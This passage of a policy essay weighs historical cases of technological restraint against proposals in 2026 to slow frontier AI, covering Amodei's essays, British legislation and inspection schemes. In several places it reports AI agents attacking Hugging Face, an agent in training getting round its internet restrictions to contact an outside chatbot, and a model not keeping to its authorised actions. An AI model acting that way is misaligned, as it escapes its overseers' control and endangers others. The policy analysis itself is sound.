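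But the records also show that the Soviet programme depended on the American one. In March 1948, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for Moscow, handed over documents about American research on the Super. Soviet leaders took them as evidence that America might be about to make major advances, and the June order followed.

This happened again after Truman's decision. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, the committee in charge of Soviet nuclear work met to discuss the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and the government had set deadlines by the end of February. America carried out its first large thermonuclear test in November 1952, and a month later Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, told its scientists to make every effort. Another American test in March 1954 convinced them that a much better design must exist, and they found it by the end of April.

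Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, wrote in 1989 that Stalin and Beria would have seen any American halt as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have rushed to exploit it. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, quotes the passage and concludes that Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, had judged the Soviet Union better than most of his colleagues. Sakharov also dismissed the idea of a joint agreement, according to the abstract of *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990).

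This is good evidence of how Stalin would have reacted to an announcement, but weaker evidence of how fast the Soviet programme would have gone without an American one. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside but, as Gorelik notes, never knew that Fuchs's report had prompted Stalin to speed it up.

The Soviet scientists also used the "others will" argument. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* points out that Sakharov justified his work at the time by the danger of an American monopoly. He remembered an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable", in a passage quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*. Each side correctly expected the other to build the bomb, and its own work had helped bring that about. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, warned in 1952 that publicly intensifying the American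 effort would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon".

### The cost of waiting

The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, only nine months after the first American test, and Strauss concluded that Truman had acted just in time. But the Soviet device was a different and much less powerful kind of weapon. The Soviet Union did not test a design like the American one until November 1955, three years after the American test.

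If America had done nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953, and had then taken the same 33 months it took from Truman's decision to the first test, it would have tested its bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union. The gap would probably have been smaller, because Soviet scientists would have had no American tests to spur them on. But Bethe thought the crucial American discovery of 1951 was largely an accident, so a later American program might have taken longer to make it.

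The physicist Herbert York made a more careful comparison and reached a similar conclusion. He thought that even in the worst case, America would have had time to produce an equivalent weapon, and its far larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Bundy finds York's argument persuasive technically but not politically, because a president who had chosen to hold back could not easily have survived the political effects of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice between the two options he was given.

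Bundy argues that America neglected a third option, which was to propose that neither side test a thermonuclear weapon. Fermi and Rabi had suggested something close to this. Theoretical research could have continued, but nobody could be sure of having a working bomb without a test, and each side could detect the other's tests from outside its borders. If Stalin had refused or cheated, America would have known and could have gone ahead after a delay of a few years at most.

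Nobody suggested a test ban to Truman. Bundy blames secrecy, hurry and personal enmity, and thinks Oppenheimer's loathing of the bomb's supporters may have pushed him into a cruder position than he needed to take. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban or kept to one. But asking would have risked little, and the offer had to come before the first test. The option was overlooked partly because people who argued that others would build the bomb anyway saw only two choices, building it at once or giving it up for good.

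### Biological weapons

Twenty years later, on 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind, but Nixon overruled them. Within about four years, the country had destroyed its stockpile.

Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons were mostly practical. Germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and may infect the side that releases them. They are also much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so a superpower that showed they were useful would help weaker countries threaten it. And America already had a better deterrent. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled him saying that America would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

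The renunciation helped produce an agreement. In 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, and the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspection system.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale. In the early 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, an agency that pretended to do civilian research, and by the 1980s tens of thousands of people were working on biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin's government admitted to the programme in 1992.

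Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons program in 1969. Anyone who predicted then that the Soviet Union would continue its own program regardless would have been right, but that doesn't mean Nixon's decision was a mistake.

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades while America had them, so there is little reason to think it would have stopped if America had continued its own programme. Keeping the weapons would also have added very little to America's ability to retaliate, since it could have answered a Soviet anthrax attack with thousands of nuclear weapons. Renouncing them saved money, removed a source of accidents and led to a treaty that nearly every country has now joined. Some of those countries have cheated, but none openly defends having biological weapons, which makes it harder to recruit scientists, buy equipment and train soldiers to use them.

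The best argument against America's decision to give up biological weapons is that it made the Soviet programme more attractive. A secret arsenal is worth more when the enemy has none and has stopped looking for yours. Western governments were slow to notice the programme, so their defences against some diseases were poor. But this is mainly a criticism of a treaty without inspections. America could have given up the weapons and still watched the Soviet Union more closely.

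Soviet officials also may not have known that America had stopped. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed Nixon was lying. He changed his mind only when he visited the old American sites in December 1991. Sakharov had expected the same reaction to a halt on the hydrogen bomb. If a rival can't see that a country has stopped, stopping may do little to set an example, even when the country keeps its word.

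### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses.

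The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them, including several from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories. Some could use only weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared microbes did not appear.

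Here the prediction that others would go ahead was wrong, at least for the seven months of the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them mostly knew each other and relied on a few public funders. They also wanted to publish their results, and a scientist who had broken the pause could hardly do so without revealing it. Nobody had to give up much, since most research continued and the delay was short.

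The rules came under more strain once there was money to be made. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the gene for insulin in bacteria. It used a gene carrier that the National Institutes of Health hadn't yet certified, and had to destroy the material and start again. Private companies that took no federal money weren't bound by the guidelines. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now, because so many scientists work for companies.

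Biopreparat's scientists were soon secretly using genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs. Asilomar's organisers had deliberately left biological warfare off the agenda. The pause therefore worked among scientists who published their research but had no effect on those who most wanted to misuse genetic engineering.

### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963, Pan American World Airways took options to buy Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. The next day, President Kennedy announced that America would build one too. Nixon defended the programme in 1969 by saying that someone was going to build supersonic airliners, and that the question was whether the world would fly in American ones. Officials forecast that airlines might buy around 500 of them.

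Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. In March 1971, both houses of Congress voted to end the funding. Boeing cancelled its aircraft and laid off thousands of workers when Seattle was already in a deep slump.

Nixon was right that other countries would build supersonic airliners. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months, on 55 flights. Concorde was an impressive aircraft and carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service, all with the British and French national carriers. Its development cost several times the original estimate, and British and French taxpayers paid for nearly all of it with no hope of getting their money back. Boeing did very well with the 747, which was slower but could carry about four times as many people.

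So America lost almost nothing by leaving the race, and probably saved a lot of money. The supporters correctly predicted what their rivals would do, but assumed without much evidence that the rivals would gain by it.

America's restraint may also have reduced its rivals' gains. In 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, which ruled out some of the most valuable routes. It might have been less willing to do so if Boeing had been about to sell hundreds of supersonic airliners. Higher fuel prices would have hurt Concorde anyway, but a country with a large market can affect whether a technology is worth building elsewhere.

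### When restraint held

The table compares these cases with frontier AI on four conditions that seem to affect whether restraint lasts.

| Technology | Value to the user | How visible cheating was | Capable actors | Who was at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Very high (military) | Tests visible, research hidden | Two at first | Mainly the enemy |
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Very hard to see | Many | The enemy, but also the user |
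| Recombinant DNA | Scientific at first, later commercial | Fairly visible, because scientists publish | Few laboratories | Laboratory staff and their neighbours |
| Supersonic airliner | High in forecasts, low in practice | Impossible to hide | Three builders | People on the ground, taxpayers |
| Frontier AI | Very high (military and commercial) | Released models visible, training mostly hidden | A handful of companies, mainly in two states | Everyone, including the developer |

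The value of frontier AI is the biggest obstacle to restraint. Nixon could give up biological weapons easily because his generals had better weapons, but frontier AI has no obvious substitute. It looks more like the hydrogen bomb, with large commercial profits added. However, a limit doesn't have to cover the whole technology. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to postpone only a few kinds of experiment. A limit on letting AI build its successor unsupervised would similarly leave most uses of AI unaffected, although developers would give up more than the biologists did if unsupervised development turned out to be the fastest way to make progress.

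Cheating would also be harder to see than it was with the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi's pledge was plausible because a weapon-builder had to set off an enormous explosion at some point, and AI development requires nothing comparable. Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell from outside what the computers are working on, just as a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes anthrax. Still, there are fewer places to watch than in biology, because training a frontier model takes far more equipment than growing bacteria.

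The small number of capable AI developers should make restraint easier, although only two states were racing to build the hydrogen bomb and they still didn't manage to discuss holding back. The biologists had more in common than those two governments did, and AI developers are somewhere in between. Many of their researchers know each other and have worked at the same companies, but their employers compete for customers and some of their governments are rivals. The number of capable developers will also grow if copying gets cheaper, so this advantage may not last long.

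The last condition is the most encouraging for people who want restraint. A hydrogen bomb is meant to destroy someone else's city, but an AI system that nobody can control would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, and possibly sooner. This would give a government a selfish reason to be careful even if its rival wasn't, but only if it believed the danger was real. The biologists believed their work could endanger them, and they stopped. Soviet officials kept their programme going after dozens of their own citizens died at Sverdlovsk, partly because the people making the decisions didn't live next to the plant.

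### Which cases get chosen

Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially since several of them change at once. All four decisions were also American, and three were made between 1969 and 1975, when Americans were unusually suspicious of large technological projects.

A more serious problem is that people choose historical cases partly because they know how they ended. Someone who wants to race will mention the hydrogen bomb, and someone who wants to pause will mention Asilomar. They also describe the cases with hindsight. The supersonic airliner now seems to have had little commercial value, but few people in the industry would have agreed in 1965. If we call a technology valuable only when countries went on to build it, we will find that countries never give up valuable technologies, but only because our definition guarantees it.

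Technologies that nobody built are also less likely to be remembered. The hydrogen bomb left memoirs and thousands of pages of testimony, while a weapon that a ministry briefly considered and dropped may have left a single memo. A list of famous technologies will therefore make it look as though someone always goes ahead. There may also be less restraint than the record suggests, because some states that appear to have held back may have cheated without being discovered. In 1985, a historian could have counted the Soviet Union as complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, when it was secretly running a biological weapons program.

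## Slowing down together, and companies that slowed alone

The government's case for taking part in AI depends on Britain having no better option, such as a workable agreement to slow down. No such agreement exists yet. But in the second half of 2026, politicians, AI workers and the head of a leading AI company all proposed steps towards one, and a few companies slowed down on their own.

### Burnham's four safeguards

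The mildest proposal came from the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called on 30 November for international agreement on four safeguards, listed in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must also serve the public, for example in medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes leaders will agree to these as the "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists for 27–28 November 2027.

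Three of the safeguards would hardly slow anyone down. The one about control might, because a developer would have to hold its system back until it could show it was able to step in. But Burnham hasn't said what should happen to a developer that fails to show this.

His warning drew on a letter dated 29 November from the directors of AISI, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In their conclusion, which Burnham read out, they wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls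 for global action*.

The directors were uncertain about the forecast, but the lack of evidence is a fact about what researchers know today, which AISI is well placed to judge. So someone who thinks the forecast is too gloomy still has to explain why it would be sensible to build much more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them.

The timetable is a problem too. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February it estimated the doubling time at under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At one doubling every five months, those tasks would be about five times as long by the time leaders met in Manchester. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then, and AISI is due to publish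 proposed standards before the Miami summit in December.

In September he cited a precedent from the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 set up small working groups that agreed on principles for each country to put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). On AI, *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no talk of a race or rivalry in the passages on governing the technology. Turobov sees this as evidence that an arms race isn't inevitable. But rivals can easily sound cooperative in documents that don't bind them, and the G20's 2019 AI principles are explicitly non-binding.

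### What the AI workers and Amodei asked for

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown yet (Nolan, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. Anthropic had made a similar call in June, when its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause (Quartz, 2026).

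Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should start slowing the improvement of their models now. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

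He asked every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes that difficult. The democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips from China, so that a slowdown wouldn't let it overtake America.

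In November he turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) has a full summary:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- A public body, or testers it approves, would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
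- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or use of a model that lacked safeguards to match its capabilities.

The waiting period is the most original of these. For example, suppose a company needs six months to build its next model with the help of its current one, but a newly finished model would let it work twice as fast. If it could use the new model immediately, it would build the next one in three months. If it had to wait 90 days, it would do half the work with the old model and the rest in another six weeks with the new one, so the next model would arrive six weeks later.

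If the new model instead speeds up the work tenfold, the next model would take 18 days without a wait and about 99 days with one. So the rule slows development only a little while AI is a modest help to researchers, and a lot when AI does most of the work and people have the least time to understand it. Anthropic's trial version lasts only 14 days, which would delay the next model by about a week in the slower example and less than two weeks in the faster one.

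However, companies could get around the rule. A company is allowed to keep using its older models during the wait, so the limit would do little once those models were good enough to build successors quickly by themselves. A company might also improve its models in many small steps, none big enough to trigger the wait.

### A legal power to stop

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026, identifying ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. Developers had told the MPs that they would never release an unsafe model, but the committee found that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met that threshold.

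The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Because these powers would cover training and testing, they could in principle prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

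But they could do so only in Britain. The committee points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. If a British regulator banned a model, people elsewhere would keep using it. Chinese developers also increasingly publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them.

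Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, has also proposed emergency powers that would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems, and even data centres, when they threaten national security. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, replied that this "only solves half the problem", because Britain relies heavily on foreign technology (ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

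A domestic power to stop is still worth having, because a government that promises other governments a slowdown has to be able to make its own companies comply. This matters most in Washington. If President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to slow down, Trump would need clear legal authority to hold up a training run at OpenAI or Google, but the accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary.

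### Prohibition

The strongest proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute called for in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern AI. They also included people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, an adviser to two Democratic presidents.

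Legislators have since introduced bills along these lines. In September 2026, Alex Sobel MP introduced a British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause AI development more generally until the country has safety rules. Both bills also seek international agreement, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

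A ban on superintelligence has to define it, which is difficult when nobody has built it. The British bill defines superintelligence by what it could do, such as neutralising or getting round the human authorities responsible for national security. By the time a test showed that a system could do that, it might be too late to enforce the law. The bill therefore also restricts "precursors", the resources and systems that could lead to superintelligence. Most of the practical arguments would be about what counts as a precursor.

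Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that slowing down wasn't enough (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). His objection has some force. If a system that nobody can control would kill everyone, delaying it by two years helps little unless researchers learn to control it in that time. A waiting period lets work resume after 90 days unless an official steps in, while the Statement keeps work banned until scientists agree that it is safe. The two proposals may therefore have the same effect when everyone can see that a model is dangerous, but very different effects when nobody knows whether it is.

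### Slowing down only if others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something only if others do it too. For example, a government might promise to limit its companies' training runs for as long as a rival government does the same.

The "others will" argument hardly applies to this kind of commitment, because nobody who makes it has to hold back while others go ahead. The prediction that China won't stop may be correct, but America could test it by making the offer, and would lose only a little time on diplomacy if China refused. As the game theory showed, two sides in a trust dilemma also need to hear this kind of offer.

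An offer to slow down together can still fail. A rival may accept, cheat and gain ground before anyone notices, or everyone may wait for others to go first. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, still hasn't taken effect because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. A less demanding condition might work better. American companies could agree to slow down for as long as no Chinese model came within, say, three months of theirs. They could then start without China, although China would have some power over when the slowdown ended.

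Amodei might not accept even an ideal version. In his second essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits and people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build AI safely. A conditional commitment answers only his worry about authoritarian states. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and suspects he would not. If so, Amodei's case for building AI doesn't depend on China.

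Britain has no frontier developer of its own, so a British promise to slow down would be worth little. Britain could still propose terms, host the talks and lend AISI's testers. The fact that no agreement exists is therefore not enough to show that Britain has no better option. Supporters of that premise would also have to show that seeking an agreement is hopeless, or that it would stop Britain from doing something more useful.

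### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement on pacing would be only as reliable as the means of checking compliance. Inspectors would have to track at least the three things below.

| What to check | What outsiders can tell now | What they would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Where the big data centres are and roughly how much power they use, but not whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one | Records from the chips, or inspectors on site |
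| Chips | Roughly how many the few makers produce, but not where smuggled or rented ones end up | A register, or chips that report their location |
| Internal use of models | Almost nothing, unless the company lets evaluators in | Access to unreleased models, staff and logs |

Some of the missing tools are on the way. Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, an American bill that, in its original 2025 form, would require exporters to ensure that advanced chips can report their location. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that an inspector could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training run. No two rival states have yet tried anything like this.

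Inspectors would also learn less from counting chips each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 90,000 chips today would take 30,000 next year, and a limit set at 50,000 would no longer cover it. Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law would have officials review the thresholds annually and eventually replace them with tests of what models can do, according to The Decoder.

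Internal use is the hardest to check and may matter most. A company's researchers can break a waiting period just by asking a new model for help with the next one, which takes no new building or extra chips. Anthropic's wait also exempts safety and security work, and it isn't always clear what counts. For example, a model that finds a bug in the training software makes the next model both safer and better.

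Embedded evaluators are the best answer so far. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Nobody outside the company could have found that out a year earlier. But Mowshowitz says that the companies haven't given evaluators quite the employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Chinese inspectors at Anthropic, or American ones at DeepSeek, would presumably get much less access.

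Companies could also get around the rules without breaking them. They might hire the most lenient evaluator, and Anthropic's June proposal tries to prevent this by having evaluators rated and assigned to companies. Mowshowitz worries more about risk reports. He can't think of a way to specify one that would be hard to game, and he complains that Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California law and another that it actually uses.

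Inspectors can check a good deal at a company that wants to cooperate. If a company doesn't, they can check only crude things, such as whether it is building another enormous data centre. A first agreement between America and China would probably have to be about those.

### What happened when companies slowed alone

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

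The change is understandable, since a company that is ahead risks less by being careful. But at most one company can have a significant lead, so if every company adopted Anthropic's new policy of pausing only when ahead, at most one would ever pause, and in a close race none would. If every company instead promised to pause if the others did, they could all pause together.

OpenAI, which hadn't made such a promise, paused several times that year. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training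 of its most capable models, and any testing or use in which they could operate tools, until it had better safeguards (Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

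In November Anthropic disclosed a delay of its own, having postponed pretraining its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

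When some companies paused, their rivals went ahead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's agent escaped its restrictions, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within days of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The companies that paused also continued some of their work. Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month it delayed pretraining, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports.

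This is what the "others will" argument predicts, but it is only weak evidence about a coordinated slowdown, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stopped to repair their own safeguards and neither offered to stay stopped if its rivals stopped too. When Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators and invited other companies to follow, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would do the same (Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026)). Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only that Amodei was right. As Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither endorsed the whole plan. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks.

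Anthropic's six-week delay is a sacrifice. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the next release came a full six weeks later, that would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The release may slip by less, because Anthropic continued smaller experiments in the meantime. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. In return, it says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

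Investors seemed not to mind. Anthropic's shares, listed at $83 earlier that month, rose about 8 per cent to about $99 in early trading on the day of Amodei's post. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as the same essay described how quickly Claude was replacing software that Anthropic used to buy, which may itself have lifted the price. In the same week that its shelved model made the news, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). A company in that position can evidently withstand a pause of a few weeks, but perhaps not a year, because customers can switch models easily and would have time to do so.

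### Protecting the leaders

A slowdown could benefit the companies already in the lead. If everyone has to advance at the same pace, nobody can overtake them. A newcomer would also have to pay for evaluators and lawyers before it has any customers. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei's plan would let the incumbents write the rules and then shut others out.

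A year earlier, in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) feared that companies would write weak rules so that they could look responsible and carry on as usual. Their example is Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional, when many campaigners had wanted to ban the police from using the technology. They also worried that a weak federal law would stop states from passing stronger ones. Amodei's November essay addresses some of these concerns. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the rules.

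A law can exempt most newcomers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, much as financial regulation applies to firms as well as their products. Such rules would exempt Le Pogam's video company, and would cover a start-up that wanted to build a frontier model only once it had enough money to try.

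Competition law is a more awkward obstacle. If rivals agree to release new products more slowly, customers lose some of the benefit of competition, and antitrust law exists largely to stop such agreements. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers companies advice on the subject. Having a government set the pace would be safer than letting the companies agree on it among themselves, because a government can at least consider whether the slowdown makes anyone safer.

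### The people who would have to wait

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows how much a delay in medical progress can matter. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean a million more deaths.

Suppose, much more optimistically, that AI would prevent every death, or about 60 million a year. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. Even counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth losing 60 million lives if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would save a million lives a year, the delay would have to lower the chance by only about one in 8,000. Someone who thinks that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of that risk, should accept the delay in both cases, while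 someone who puts the risk at one in a million should reject it in both.

The calculation depends on researchers using the year well. If they learned nothing, people would have died for no benefit, so Amodei is right to ask what anyone would do with the extra time. The loss would be smaller than these figures suggest, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models.

### Who holds the brake

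Le Pogam also objected that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI and hardly at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. A regulator that can stop any company's training run can ruin that company. It might favour the president's friends, or demand changes to a model's answers on political questions as a condition of a licence. The White House has already kept American models from an ally's testers for weeks, so it's plausible that a government would use such a power for its own ends.

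The Commons committee would have AISI supply the evidence, ministers decide how much risk the country should accept and answer to Parliament for that decision, and a separate regulator enforce the limits. Amodei asks for clear procedures before the authorities can block a model. Neither arrangement would restrain a government that had stopped caring about the rules, but both would make its actions easier for others to see.

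The power to stop AI development is also less dangerous than the power to build AI, as long as the power to stop covers the government's own projects. An official who halts a training run doesn't gain a superintelligent system. But if the law exempted military or intelligence projects, the government could stop everyone else and carry on alone, in secret and without outside evaluators. Its rivals would assume it was doing this and would have little reason to keep their own promises.

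## How public worry becomes policy, and what weight it deserves

Voters will partly determine whether a government ever uses a power to stop AI development. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but that opinion affects policy only if people act on it. In 2026 they could do so by choosing candidates, blocking data centres near their homes and asking legislators for laws. The AI industry could also try to influence policy, and it had more money to do so.

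### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56 per cent, but says the question covered AI as well as data centres.

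AI was a low priority in two other polls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Gallup's respondents ranked AI and data centres tenth out of 11 issues. In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1 per cent of voters considered them the most important issue in deciding their vote.

These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who cares most about prices but also considers AI a major factor counts towards NBC's 56 per cent, yet she would answer "prices" if the New York Times asked for her most important issue. Questions that allow only one answer produce low figures for nearly every issue. When the New York Times/Siena poll asked for the country's most important problem, the economy came first with 22 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*.

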